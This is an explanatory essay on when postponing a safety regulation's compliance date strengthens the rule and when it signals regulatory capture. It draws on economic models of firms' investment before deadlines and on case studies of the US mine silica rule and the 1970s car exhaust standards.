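# When delaying a safety regulation strengthens it and when it signals capture

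## What it means to delay a rule, and what counts as capture

A safety regulation usually has two dates. It becomes part of the law on the effective date, but firms do not have to obey it until the compliance date, which can be months or years later. This gives them time to buy equipment, train staff or redesign a product. Legislatures, regulators and courts often push the compliance date back, as they have with limits on car exhaust, capital requirements for banks, collision-prevention systems for trains and, more recently, duties on artificial intelligence systems in the European Union. Supporters of a postponement tend to argue that firms cannot comply yet and that a rule with an impossible date will fail, while opponents tend to argue that the industry is escaping its obligations.

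A delay that will save a rule and one that will weaken it look the same when they are announced. In April 2024 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the US agency that regulates mines, halved the limit on silica, a mineral dust that damages the lungs. The new limit was 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air over an eight-hour shift, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA temporarily pauses enforcement of silica final rule*. Coal mines had until 14 April 2025 to comply. Six days before that deadline, MSHA announced that it would not enforce the rule until 18 August. Bloomberg Law's *Mine Agency Places Silica Rule Enforcement on Temporary Pause* (2025) reports that MSHA cited unexpected cuts at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which supports it with research and training, and the need to help laboratories master the method of analysing dust. A regulator could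 have given these reasons whether it wanted the rule to work or wanted to be rid of it. Twenty months later, no mine has had to meet the new limit.

### Forms of delay

A government can give firms more time in five main ways.

- It can suspend the date. With MSHA's *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica and Improving Respiratory Protection* (2026), a notice of April 2026, the agency postponed the silica changes for metal and nonmetal mines "indefinitely, pending judicial review".
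- It can phase the rule in, on a schedule that it fixes when it adopts the rule. The US water pollution law of 1972 set limits for existing factories in two stages, the first due by 1 July 1977, according to a court opinion on the legal site Justia.
- It can exempt particular firms while the rule binds the rest. In the early 1970s agencies in Missouri gave an electricity company one-year variances (permissions to depart from a rule) for its coal-fired plants around St. Louis.
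- It can leave the date alone and decline to enforce it. The Obama administration did this with parts of the Affordable Care Act, its health insurance law, to give the public longer to prepare. The example comes from the Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion*.
- It can reopen the content of the rule. In November 2026 MSHA proposed new versions of the silica rule's medical and monitoring duties and kept the exposure limit, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026).

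One rule can be delayed in several of these ways. Three days after MSHA stopped enforcing the silica rule, a federal appeals court halted its compliance dates at the request of industry groups. Safety+Health's *MSHA silica rule on hold 'indefinitely,' agency says* reports that the agency told the court in late 2025 that it would reconsider portions of the rule. The indefinite postponement followed in April 2026 and the proposal in November.

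American courts treat an open-ended suspension of a rule as close to a repeal. *Unreasonable Delays* (Heinzerling, 2018) traces the reasoning to a 1982 case about toxic water pollutants. The court held that if an agency could postpone a rule's effective date without public procedure, it could take the rule through every required step and then abolish it by postponing it forever. Courts therefore usually require an agency to publish a proposed suspension and invite comments, just as it must for a new rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. MSHA skipped that step in April 2026, saying it was only carrying out a court order.

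The timing of a delay matters as much as its form. Brookings' *How the Trump administration can legally delay Obama-era regulations* explains that a firm gains little from a rule's repeal once it has paid to comply, so opponents need the delay before firms spend the money. Economists have built formal models of a firm's choice between investing and waiting.

### The vocabulary of schedules

Lawyers and economists call a rule technology-forcing if it sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet and a date by which firms must develop the technology to meet it. The U.S. Supreme Court described this approach in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976). The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 required each state to write a plan to bring its air up to national health standards, and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve any plan that met the listed criteria. Union Electric, a Missouri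 electricity company, argued that it had no workable or affordable way to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions. The Court held unanimously that the EPA could not reject a plan for that reason, because Congress had meant to force the development of controls that looked infeasible. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill, had warned that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

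The same law contained a long-stop date, the latest date on which a requirement takes effect whatever else happens. States had to meet the health standards within three years of the plan's approval. The House of Representatives had proposed only "a reasonable time", and Congress rejected that wording. It also told states to meet the standards sooner wherever practicable, so that they would not put off the work until the last month.

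A milestone is a dated, checkable step that a firm or regulator must complete before the final deadline. The state plans served as milestones because the EPA could read a plan years before it could tell whether the air over St. Louis was clean. An interim standard is a weaker requirement that binds while the full one is on hold. Mines in the United States have one by default, since MSHA told operators in *Silica Enforcement for Metal and Nonmetal and Coal Mines* (2026) that it would keep enforcing the old silica limits for as long as the court's order lasts.

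A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) recommends such clauses as a way to make lawmakers review old rules. When the clause is attached to a safety rule, the protection ends if nobody acts. The American security programme for high-risk chemical plants ended this way in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). A sunset clause can also limit relief from a rule, so that the protection returns unless the relief is renewed. Missouri's three variances lasted one year each. Two had expired, and the company was seeking extensions, when the EPA notified it in May 1974 that its plants were in violation.

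### What counts as capture

The accusation that an industry has "captured" its regulator owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry normally acquires regulation for itself and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and price-fixing. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated it with Stigler ever since.

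Stigler's main example shows why a strict rule is poor evidence that regulators are serving the public. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the weight limits for four-wheeled trucks in 48 states with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail journey and the quality of the roads. States with longer rail journeys, where trucks threatened railways less, had looser limits, by about 2,900 pounds for each 100 extra miles. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states. For six-wheeled trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and road quality had no clear effect, so this second test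 is weaker than Stigler's summary suggests.

Rules with real benefits can also favour established firms. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views appear in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), gives the example of drug approval. Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. An incumbent that has already complied might lobby against delaying a strict rule, because newcomers must pay to comply too.

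Stigler told researchers to work out the purpose of a law from who gains by it. The trouble is that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. In their definition, capture means that regulation, as written or as applied, goes repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

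- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry set out to cause the move, and did enough to explain a good part of it.

Lobbying followed by delay falls well short of this. The lobbying shows that firms wanted more time and acted to get it. It doesn't show whether more time was bad for the public, which depends on whether anyone could have complied by the original date and at what cost. It also doesn't show whether the lobbying caused the delay. Heinzerling notes that every American administration from Ronald Reagan's to Donald Trump's first froze some of its predecessor's unfinished rules on taking office. Such a freeze can include a rule that no firm has complained about. Heinzerling adds that many of the officials who guided the 2017 rollbacks had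 come straight from lobbying for the industries concerned. That is a good reason to investigate, but on Carpenter and Moss's standard it proves little beyond a motive.

The silica rule meets part of the test for capture. Industry clearly acted, since the National Stone, Sand & Gravel Association sued, called the rule "deeply arbitrary" and won the halt. But MSHA had stopped enforcing the rule three days before the court acted, and it gave a reason that outsiders could check. Judges ordered the halt, and winning a lawsuit is not obviously a way of bending regulation against the public. The remaining possible evidence of capture is the November 2026 proposal. *Updated Silica Dust Rule for Miners* (gHale, 2026) reports that MSHA presents it as a set of practical, risk-based improvements, while *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (Hicks, 2026) reports that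 groups campaigning against black lung disease called it an "earlier death sentence". Which side is right depends on a factual question, whether mines with more discretion over monitoring would miss exposures above the limit.

Carpenter and Moss accept that some real capture will go undetected under such a high standard, but they think false alarms are currently the more common error. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In the weak form, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. In the strong form, the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one. Delay mostly falls under what they call corrosive capture, in which organised firms make a rule less demanding than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Stigler's railways, by contrast, wanted a stricter rule for somebody else.

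The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest, because people do so in incompatible ways. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for delays, because the statute often sets both the goal and the date, but less well when the legislature itself votes for the postponement, because the vote also changes the standard for judging the delay.

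### How to judge the outcome

Outcomes are easier to document than intent, so it helps to record what happened to a rule before arguing about who caused it. Four questions cover most of what to record.

The final requirement is in place only when firms must meet it and somebody enforces it. The core of the silica rule took legal effect on 17 June 2024, but no mine has had to comply with it yet.

The strength of a delayed rule depends on more than its numerical limit. MSHA's proposal keeps the limit at 50 micrograms and the level that triggers further duties at 25, but a limit is weaker when firms measure less often or when it covers fewer firms.

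The harm done during a delay depends heavily on what stays in force. Miners still have the old silica limits, so the harm is the extra disease from breathing up to twice as much dust as the new rule would allow. Silicosis usually takes years to appear, so the extra cases will be counted late. Chemical plants had no such fallback. Their owners lost the means to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, and GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit of September 2026, reports that nothing has replaced it. About 89 million people live or work near a plant with high-risk chemicals.

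Delaying a rule can be useful if the added time produces working equipment, trained laboratories, cheaper controls or better measurements. But an agency can also lose capacity during a delay. GAO found that the agency that ran the chemical programme cut its staff working on the chemical sector from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so any revival would start with far fewer people.

A delay is productive if firms and regulators use the time to make compliance possible and the rule then takes effect at about its original strength or stronger. It is erosion if it is followed by a weaker rule, another postponement or no rule. Capture can cause erosion, but either can occur without the other. The silica rule's delay counts as erosion so far because one postponement has led to another. It would stop counting as erosion if MSHA brought the limit into force with monitoring that could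 detect a breach.

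## Models of why firms invest before a deadline or wait for relief

If a new silica limit never takes effect, a mine owner who installed dust controls early will have spent money that owners who waited kept. So each owner has to guess whether the government will keep its deadline, which is hard partly because the government's best choice can change before then. When a legislature adopts a rule, it wants firms to start preparing. If few have prepared by the deadline, enforcement may close plants or push firms into hurried and expensive measures, and the public may be better off with a weaker rule. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the plan that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out when the deadline comes. Firms can anticipate this, which gives them a reason not to prepare.

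Some firms do invest ahead of a deadline, although the argument, taken to its end, predicts that none ever will. American carmakers complained loudly about the exhaust limits of the 1970s and won some delay, but they installed the equipment. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, tried to explain how a government can enforce such a rule.

### A deadline with a chance of relief

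Kleit's model has one firm and one government. The legislature sets a standard S, such as a required improvement in fuel economy. Before the deadline, the firm invests F at a cost of aF². The government then decides whether to keep the standard or relax it. The firm closes any remaining gap with late compliance H, at a cost of bH². Usually b is larger than a, because late measures are crude. For example, a carmaker that has not redesigned its engines can still meet a fuel economy rule by selling fewer large cars.

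Because the cost of each step rises with the square of the improvement made in it, each further unit costs more than the one before, so the cheapest plan divides the improvement between the two steps. If society values each unit at v, the efficient amounts are F* = v/(2a) early and H* = v/(2b) late, and the legislature sets S at their sum.

With a = 1, b = 3 and v = 6, the efficient plan is 3 units early and 1 unit late. It costs 9 + 3 = 12 and the improvement is worth 24. If the firm did nothing early, enforcing the standard would make it produce all 4 units late, at a cost of 48 for the same benefit of 24. A government that then weighed only future costs and benefits would cut the standard to 1 unit, which costs 3 and is worth 6.

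The relaxed standard always equals what the firm has already done plus a fixed amount, H*. A firm that has done more therefore gets a tougher relaxed standard and has as much work left as a firm that has done less. If relief is certain, early investment gains the firm nothing.

In Kleit's account relief is uncertain because two parts of the government want different things. The agency always wants to enforce, since the congressional committee that oversees its budget pushed for the standard in the first place. The president considers the whole country and would relax the rule if the firm were not ready, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. The firm knows only the probability p that the president can do so. Its expected cost is

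aF² + p·bH*² + (1 − p)·b(S − F)²

Early investment reduces only the last term, the cost of late work if the government enforces. The firm keeps investing until the cost of one more unit, 2aF, equals the saving it expects from that unit, 2(1 − p)b(S − F). Solving for F and dividing by F* gives the share of the efficient early investment that the firm makes:

k(p) = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + b(1 − p))

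With the same numbers as before:

| Chance of relief, p | Share of efficient early investment, k(p) | Early investment, F | Cost of late compliance if the government enforces | Society's gain if the government grants relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 27 |

Investment falls slowly at first as the chance of relief rises. A 50% chance reduces it by only a fifth, and most of the drop comes when firms are nearly sure that the government will give way. The expectation of relief tends to confirm itself because, as the last column shows, firms that count on relief prepare so little that granting it becomes the sensible decision.

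### Why relief today weakens the next deadline

The formula describes a final deadline, but carmakers and many other firms face one deadline after another, so Kleit adds a second period. If the president grants relief in the first period, the firm learns that the president can overrule the agency. For the next deadline, p rises to 1, k(p) falls to zero and the firm makes no early investment. In the worked example, society would lose up to 9 in the second period, the value of the three early units minus their cost.

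This future loss deters a public-spirited president from granting relief for small shortfalls, so they don't help the firm. If the firm invested 2.5 units instead of 3, relief would save society 0.75 now but could cost it more than 8 later, so the president would refuse. If the firm invested nothing, relief would save 27 and the president would grant it. Kleit concludes that a firm will either meet the standard or miss it "by a great deal". With even odds of relief and a single deadline, the firm in the example makes 80 per cent of the efficient investment. With two deadlines, it makes about 43 per cent before the first, the most it can invest and still be sure of relief from any president able to grant it.

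Kleit also calculated the highest p at which the firm still meets the first standard. For a government that values the next period almost as much as this one, this limit is 0.545 when late compliance costs the same as early investment (b = 1) and 0.443 when b = 3, and it levels off at around 0.43 as b rises further. Making late compliance more expensive does not raise the limit, because it gives the firm more reason to invest early but also makes enforcement worse for the government. The limit falls further if the government is short-sighted. At b = 3, it drops to 0.159 when the government gives the next period only about a fifth of the weight of the present one, as it might before an election.

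Kleit suggests that a government may have to be less "reasonable" if it wants firms to believe it. In the model, this means leaving the decision with an agency that will not relent. Agencies can also set deadlines for themselves to make their commitments more credible, a practice that Mastrodimos (2023) examines in the *Stanford Law Review*. But credibility depends on a record of meeting deadlines, and US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines.

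### Hidden capability and rival firms

Kleit assumes that everyone knows what compliance will cost, but in Yao's *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988), the regulator does not know what the industry could invent. An industry that plans its research jointly then has a reason to invest too little, because progress would show the regulator that a stricter standard is feasible. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (1995) compares it to prisoners of war learning not to work hard at first because the camp would raise their quota.

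A request for more time is hard to judge when regulators cannot see what firms are able to do. Poor results may mean that the standard was out of reach or that the industry chose not to find out whether it could meet it, and regulators cannot tell which from the results alone.

Competing firms may be unable to hold back in this way. In Puller (2006), *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator announces a standard and each firm invests in cheaper ways of meeting it. The regulator sets the final standard after seeing what the firms have achieved, and the firms then compete for customers. A firm that innovates still suffers from the ratchet, since its success leads to a stricter rule. But the stricter rule also raises its rivals' costs, so a firm with a lead can gain overall.

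In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator who is free to revise the standard does no research, and society gets 83 per cent of the possible gain from regulation. If the regulator can commit in advance, society gets 98 per cent. With two equal competitors, society gets 99 per cent without commitment and 100 per cent with it, so commitment hardly matters. Neither firm can keep the standard low alone, because the other could innovate and leave it with higher costs.

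More surprisingly, a regulator who cannot commit gets more innovation than one who can when one firm can comply at a moderately lower cost than the other. The lower-cost firm innovates more in the hope of a standard that will drive its rival out of the market. If the cost gap is small, the regulator instead lowers the standard to keep the market competitive, and if it is very large, the regulator does not regulate at all. Copying also removes the incentive to innovate, so in a version where four-fifths of any invention spills over to the competitor, neither of two equal firms innovates.

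Puller's real cases include DuPont's support for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and the oil company Unocal's role in Californian petrol standards. In June 1991 Unocal showed Californian regulators research on cheap ways to make petrol burn more cleanly. Five months later the regulators adopted a standard that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but had not mentioned. Courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. A firm that argues for a strict rule, or against postponing one, may be protecting a similar advantage over its competitors. Its support is some evidence that compliance is possible, but very little evidence that the rule is good for the public.

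Competition does not always speed up adoption. In *Imperfect Competition and the Adoption of Clean Technology*, Hoarau and Ponssard (2025) studied cement producers deciding when to install carbon capture, a large investment they cannot recover. Their firms adopt it together and later than society would want. This probably differs from Puller's result because the cement producers face a carbon cost that rises on a fixed path, so no firm can bring on a stricter rule by moving first.

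### Choosing the date

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné describe the dilemma of a government that wants a workable deadline. If it waits until the industry is ready, firms have a reason to stay unready, but if it fixes a date regardless, it will want to move the date when firms turn out to be unprepared. Their solution is a threat that the government may carry out at any time.

In their model, one domestic firm has to complete two stages of development to reach a standard that already exists abroad. In each period, the government either imposes the standard, which forces the firm to license foreign technology, or waits. If development would pay for itself, the government can wait. If development is so expensive that no threat would make the firm try, the government should regulate immediately. Between these cases, the government regulates with a probability just high enough each period to keep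 the firm working, and lowers that probability once the firm has finished the first stage.

In the same model, the more the government values having a domestic technology, the less effort the firm makes. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné describe governments that care too openly about their industry's competitiveness as "taken hostage". A legislature is unlikely to announce a lottery over its own rules, but the principle that extra time should follow demonstrated progress does not require one.

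Theory also offers some support for tying a standard to firms' readiness. Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020) describes a model in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more firms are able to meet it. Such a policy can be better at encouraging firms to develop a green technology than one that ignores how many can comply. Readiness is a bad trigger for a stricter rule when firms can hold back together, but a better one when each firm hopes its own progress will bring on a rule its competitors cannot meet.

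The choice of date also interacts with the penalty for missing it. Golmohammadi, Kraft and Monemian (2024), in *Setting the deadline and the penalty policy for a new environmental standard*, modelled two competing firms that invest to comply and pay a penalty if they are late. They found that a government should not choose a date that only one firm can meet unless that firm is far better at development or production than the other. They also compared a penalty for each period of lateness with a penalty on each unit sold. If the penalty does not change how much the firms produce, the government either prefers the per-unit penalty or is indifferent between the two.

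In theory, firmly committing to a rule and its date does not always serve the public best. Theilen and Tomori (2023), in *Regulatory commitment versus non-commitment*, modelled a car market with emission standards and subsidies for electric cars. Commitment to the standard led to lower emissions and more electric cars. Yet when pollution did severe damage, overall welfare was higher without commitment, because consumers benefited from buying more cars in total. The result covers only local air pollution and should not be assumed to hold for other rules.

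### The case for waiting

Economists have an argument for delay, called the option value of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave it a standard form in the 1990s. The argument applies when an investment cannot be undone, its value is uncertain and time will reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose safety equipment costs 100 and has no resale value. From next year on, its protection will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal odds. Buying now brings an expected gain of 10, plus whatever protection is worth during the first year, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favor buying now. Waiting a year and buying only if the protection turns out to be worth 160 brings a gain of 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the first year's protection is worth more than 20.

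In *A Stationary Equilibrium Model of Green Technology Adoption with Endogenous Carbon Price* (2024), polluting firms switch to cleaner equipment only when conditions pass a threshold. A higher carbon price or an installation subsidy lowers this threshold, so firms invest earlier.

The argument justifies a postponement only if someone will learn something useful in the extra time. Often that knowledge comes from installing the equipment, so if every firm waits, nobody learns what it costs. Firms may also be waiting to see whether the government will give way. A hint that the deadline could move makes waiting more attractive, but firms learn nothing about dust or engines from that kind of waiting.

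The argument fails more seriously when the harm is as permanent as the investment. A mine owner who buys equipment too early loses money, but a miner who develops silicosis does not recover. Delay is then the irreversible step, and the option worth preserving is the miner's health. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) analyses activities that bring benefits each year but raise the risk of an irreversible catastrophe once their accumulated total crosses an unknown tipping point. The officials in charge hold biased beliefs about where that point is. In these conditions, society does better with a cap on early activity, even though the cap limits the officials' discretion to respond to what they see.

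### Sunset clauses and who must act

A bill can fail in committee, in either chamber or by presidential veto, so whoever needs a new law is at a disadvantage. A sunset clause shifts that disadvantage from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to pass a repeal, to its supporters, who must pass a renewal.

When a safety rule has no expiry date, the industry has to win a vote to escape it. *Do Impossible Regulatory Deadlines Cause Faster Progress?* (Legal Planet, 2019) argues that this kept the American pollution laws of the 1970s effective after the political consensus behind them collapsed. Industry had to ask Congress for relief or petition the agencies for extensions, and defenders of the laws could demand further progress in return. The article attributes this partly to luck, since Congress had little reason to expect the collapse. It also notes that California has met a series of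 ambitious but attainable carbon emissions targets on schedule.

A sunset on the rule shifts the burden of winning a vote to its defenders, and a handful of opponents or a crowded legislative calendar can defeat them, as the chemical plant programme showed. Kleit's formula covers this case too, because early investment pays off only if the rule survives. A firm that sees a 50 per cent chance of the rule lapsing therefore invests as much as one that sees a 50 per cent chance of relief.

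A sunset on the relief has the opposite effect. The industry has to argue for an extension, so p for the next deadline is lower than it would be after an open-ended suspension. A sunset also fits the option value argument well, because the government gets a fixed period in which to learn and the rule returns if nobody can show that something has changed. The effect depends on how hard the relief is to renew. If an agency can extend it by publishing a notice, the industry has lost very little. MSHA's postponement of the silica rule has no expiry date, so people who want the limit enforced must get a court or the agency to act.

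### Relief without capture

The president in Kleit's model and the regulator in Puller's both try to maximise public welfare. Neither takes bribes or hopes for a job in the industry, yet both relax rules. So a postponement that favours an industry can come from an honest official facing unprepared firms.

This complicates Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which asks whether industry action moved policy away from the public interest. A firm that deliberately underinvests has acted, but whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on when one measures it. Relief is the better choice on the day of the deadline, but measured from the day the legislature passed the rule, the public gets 3 instead of the 12 it would have gained in the worked example. The earlier date seems fairer, because otherwise an industry could excuse any delay by causing it. But using that date only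 works if the original standard was achievable, which the two sides usually disagree about.

A good test would be how much firms had invested before they asked for relief. In Kleit's model, the government cannot see this until it has to decide whether to grant relief, when only expensive late measures are left. Milestones would let it see a shortfall while the cheaper route was still open, but the model does not include them, so it does not show how much they would help.

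The models also simplify real industries. Kleit's model has one firm and two periods, and in one range of cases its solution requires the president to decide at random whether to grant relief, which Kleit admits may not be realistic. Puller assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs, and declines to generalise from the example because the results change with the shape of the cost and demand curves. In both models a firm can always comply at some price, so neither covers a standard that is physically impossible to meet. Firms do not lobby in either model and influence the government only through what they have or have not built.

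The largest gap is that Kleit's model has no way of measuring p, how likely firms think relief is, for an actual rule. Everything in the account depends on p. Puller suggests that to test theories of this kind, researchers would need to find firms that face both fixed and adjustable rules, or regulators who differ in their power to commit.

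## United States car exhaust standards, 1970 to 1981

Kleit asked why American carmakers fought their exhaust limits and then installed the equipment to meet them. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 required new cars, from the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel that helps to form smog) than 1970 models were allowed to emit. Regulators and Congress then postponed the limits several times. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, both at their original strength. The nitrogen oxides limit also took effect in 1981, but it allowed two and a half times as much as the 1970 law had specified.

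### The antitrust suit of 1969

Before 1970, federal law tied exhaust limits to what existing technology could do, so the pace of improvement depended largely on what carmakers chose to develop. In 1967 the US health secretary told senators that the technology had "tended to meander along" until a regulation pulled it forward. The D.C. Circuit quoted the remark in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court case about the 1975 deadline.

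In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. Its lawyers had described their evidence in a confidential memorandum, which a congressman published in 1971. The Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted it in a volume of hearings, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Under a 1955 agreement, the companies shared their patents on pollution-control devices without royalties, which removed the reward for inventing one first. The lawyers also found agreements to announce discoveries jointly and to install devices only on a common date.

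One example was a valve that sends fumes leaking from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors found in 1959 that a valve in use since before the Second World War did this well. The companies fitted it to 1961 models in California but to cars elsewhere in the country only from 1963, although General Motors could have supplied it everywhere for 1962.

In March 1964 the trade association announced that its members aimed to fit exhaust controls to 1967 models sold in California. A Ford document recommended keeping 1967 as the company's "public posture" while it prepared for 1966. That June, California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and under state law this made controls compulsory on 1966 models. By August the carmakers had announced that they would meet the earlier date with their own systems.

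This is the joint restraint that Yao's model describes, and it is a good reason to distrust an industry's own estimate of how soon it can comply. The memorandum presents only the prosecution's case, which no court tested. The prosecution's lawyers also concluded that they could not prove a boycott of the independent manufacturers.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned agreements to delay installation. It also barred the companies for ten years from making joint statements to regulators about whether they could meet a standard, unless the agency had asked for one in writing. Each carmaker therefore had to argue its own case over the 1975 limits, and their accounts soon differed.

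### The escape hatch

In June 1971 the EPA turned the 90 per cent cut into limits for 1975 of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles. Nitrogen oxides had to fall to 0.4 grams per mile in 1976.

Because the limits were technology-forcing, Congress included what Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". From January 1972 a carmaker could ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, and the agency had 60 days to answer. It could agree only if four conditions held:

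- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made "all good faith efforts" to comply;
- the company had shown that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences, an independent scientific body, nor other information had indicated that the technology was available.

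The suspension was a conditional extension with unusually complete safeguards. The applicant had to show that the technology to meet the limits was not available, and outside scientists had to study the same question. A company that had not tried to meet the limits was not supposed to get a suspension. If the EPA granted one, it had to set interim limits at the strictest level that available technology could reach, allowing for cost. The law did not let the agency suspend the same limits twice.

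### The refusal of 1972 and the court's answer

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for a delay in the spring of 1972. Of the 500 test cars for which the EPA had results, only one had met both limits, and none had run the full 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the agency, nevertheless refused all five applications on 12 May, because EPA staff predicted that the companies could comply in time.

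The prediction multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine has settled, by a factor for deterioration up to 50,000 miles. The National Academy used a factor of 2.5, so a car would have to emit no more than 0.16 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles to stay within the limit of 0.41 at 50,000. For Ford, the EPA used 0.80, so a car could emit 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles, above the limit, and still pass. The EPA was predicting that emissions would fall with age, partly because it assumed the owner would replace the catalyst once.

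The carmakers sued, and in February 1973 the appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. The court noted that the agency had never explained why it expected Ford's emissions not to get worse. The agency had also estimated General Motors' results by calculating how its cars without catalysts would perform with catalysts that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested. The forecast for three companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. The court held that the companies had proved their case with real test results, and that an agency relying on a prediction to overcome such results must show that its method is reliable.

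Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the court, then compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. If it wrongly granted a suspension, the air would be somewhat dirtier than necessary. The National Academy expected a one-year delay to have little effect, because 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars. If the EPA wrongly refused, companies might reach 1975 with cars they could not legally sell, and about one job in seven depended on making cars.

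George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was the safer mistake, because the agency could always relax the limits later but could hardly tighten them again once companies had relied on a suspension. Leventhal replied that late relief would punish whoever had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If any of the three big companies failed to meet the limits in 1974, the EPA would probably loosen them to what the slowest could manage, and a company that had already tooled up for the strict limits would be left with cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'.

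This effect, which Kleit's one-firm model leaves out, suggests that an extension does much less harm to early investors if the regulator grants it before companies commit to their production lines than if it does so at the last minute.

The court also saw the suspension as a safety valve that made the rest of the law easier to enforce. It stressed that the 1976 deadline was absolute and that its ruling did not support further delays. It did not order a suspension, because Ruckelshaus had not yet ruled on the public interest or on good faith. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges were poorly equipped to assess engine tests. He would have required the EPA to allow some cross-examination and a chance to challenge its method before the decision.

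### One more year, with interim limits

The second round of hearings produced better evidence than the first. The EPA let the carmakers criticise its proposed method and analysed each engine family separately. By then, six General Motors cars had run 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end and two almost did. The EPA was confident that General Motors could certify at least 93 per cent of its sales for 1975, compared with 55 per cent for Ford, 26 per cent each for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. The industry-wide figure was 66 per cent, which Ruckelshaus thought too low to meet basic demand for cars.

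Ruckelshaus said the decisive reason, however, was the risk in production. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in a year, and nobody had mass-produced the type. General Motors warned that it had compressed its usual testing of machinery to keep the date possible. Ruckelshaus said such warnings would have carried little weight from carmakers alone, but two suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, gave similar ones. Their evidence against a full launch in 1975 was persuasive because they had an interest in selling catalysts or catalyst parts as soon as possible.

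The suppliers' evidence was somewhat less disinterested than Ruckelshaus supposed, because they also depended on the carmakers' goodwill. According to the Justice Department's memorandum, Walker had stayed in pollution control partly to protect its position as a supplier of mufflers. At the same hearings, the catalyst maker Engelhard Industries testified that Chrysler had turned it down partly because of what Engelhard had told the EPA in 1972. Ruckelshaus could not establish whether this was true.

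On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits, one set for California and one for the other states. The table compares them with the EPA's figures for uncontrolled cars, 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide. The national hydrocarbon limit of 1.5 grams, for example, was 17 per cent of the uncontrolled figure, a cut of 83 per cent.

| Limit | Hydrocarbons, grams per mile | Carbon monoxide, grams per mile | Cut from uncontrolled cars |
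|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 66% and 68% |
| Interim, national, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 83% for both |
| Interim, California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 90% for both |
| Full limit in the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 95% and 96% |

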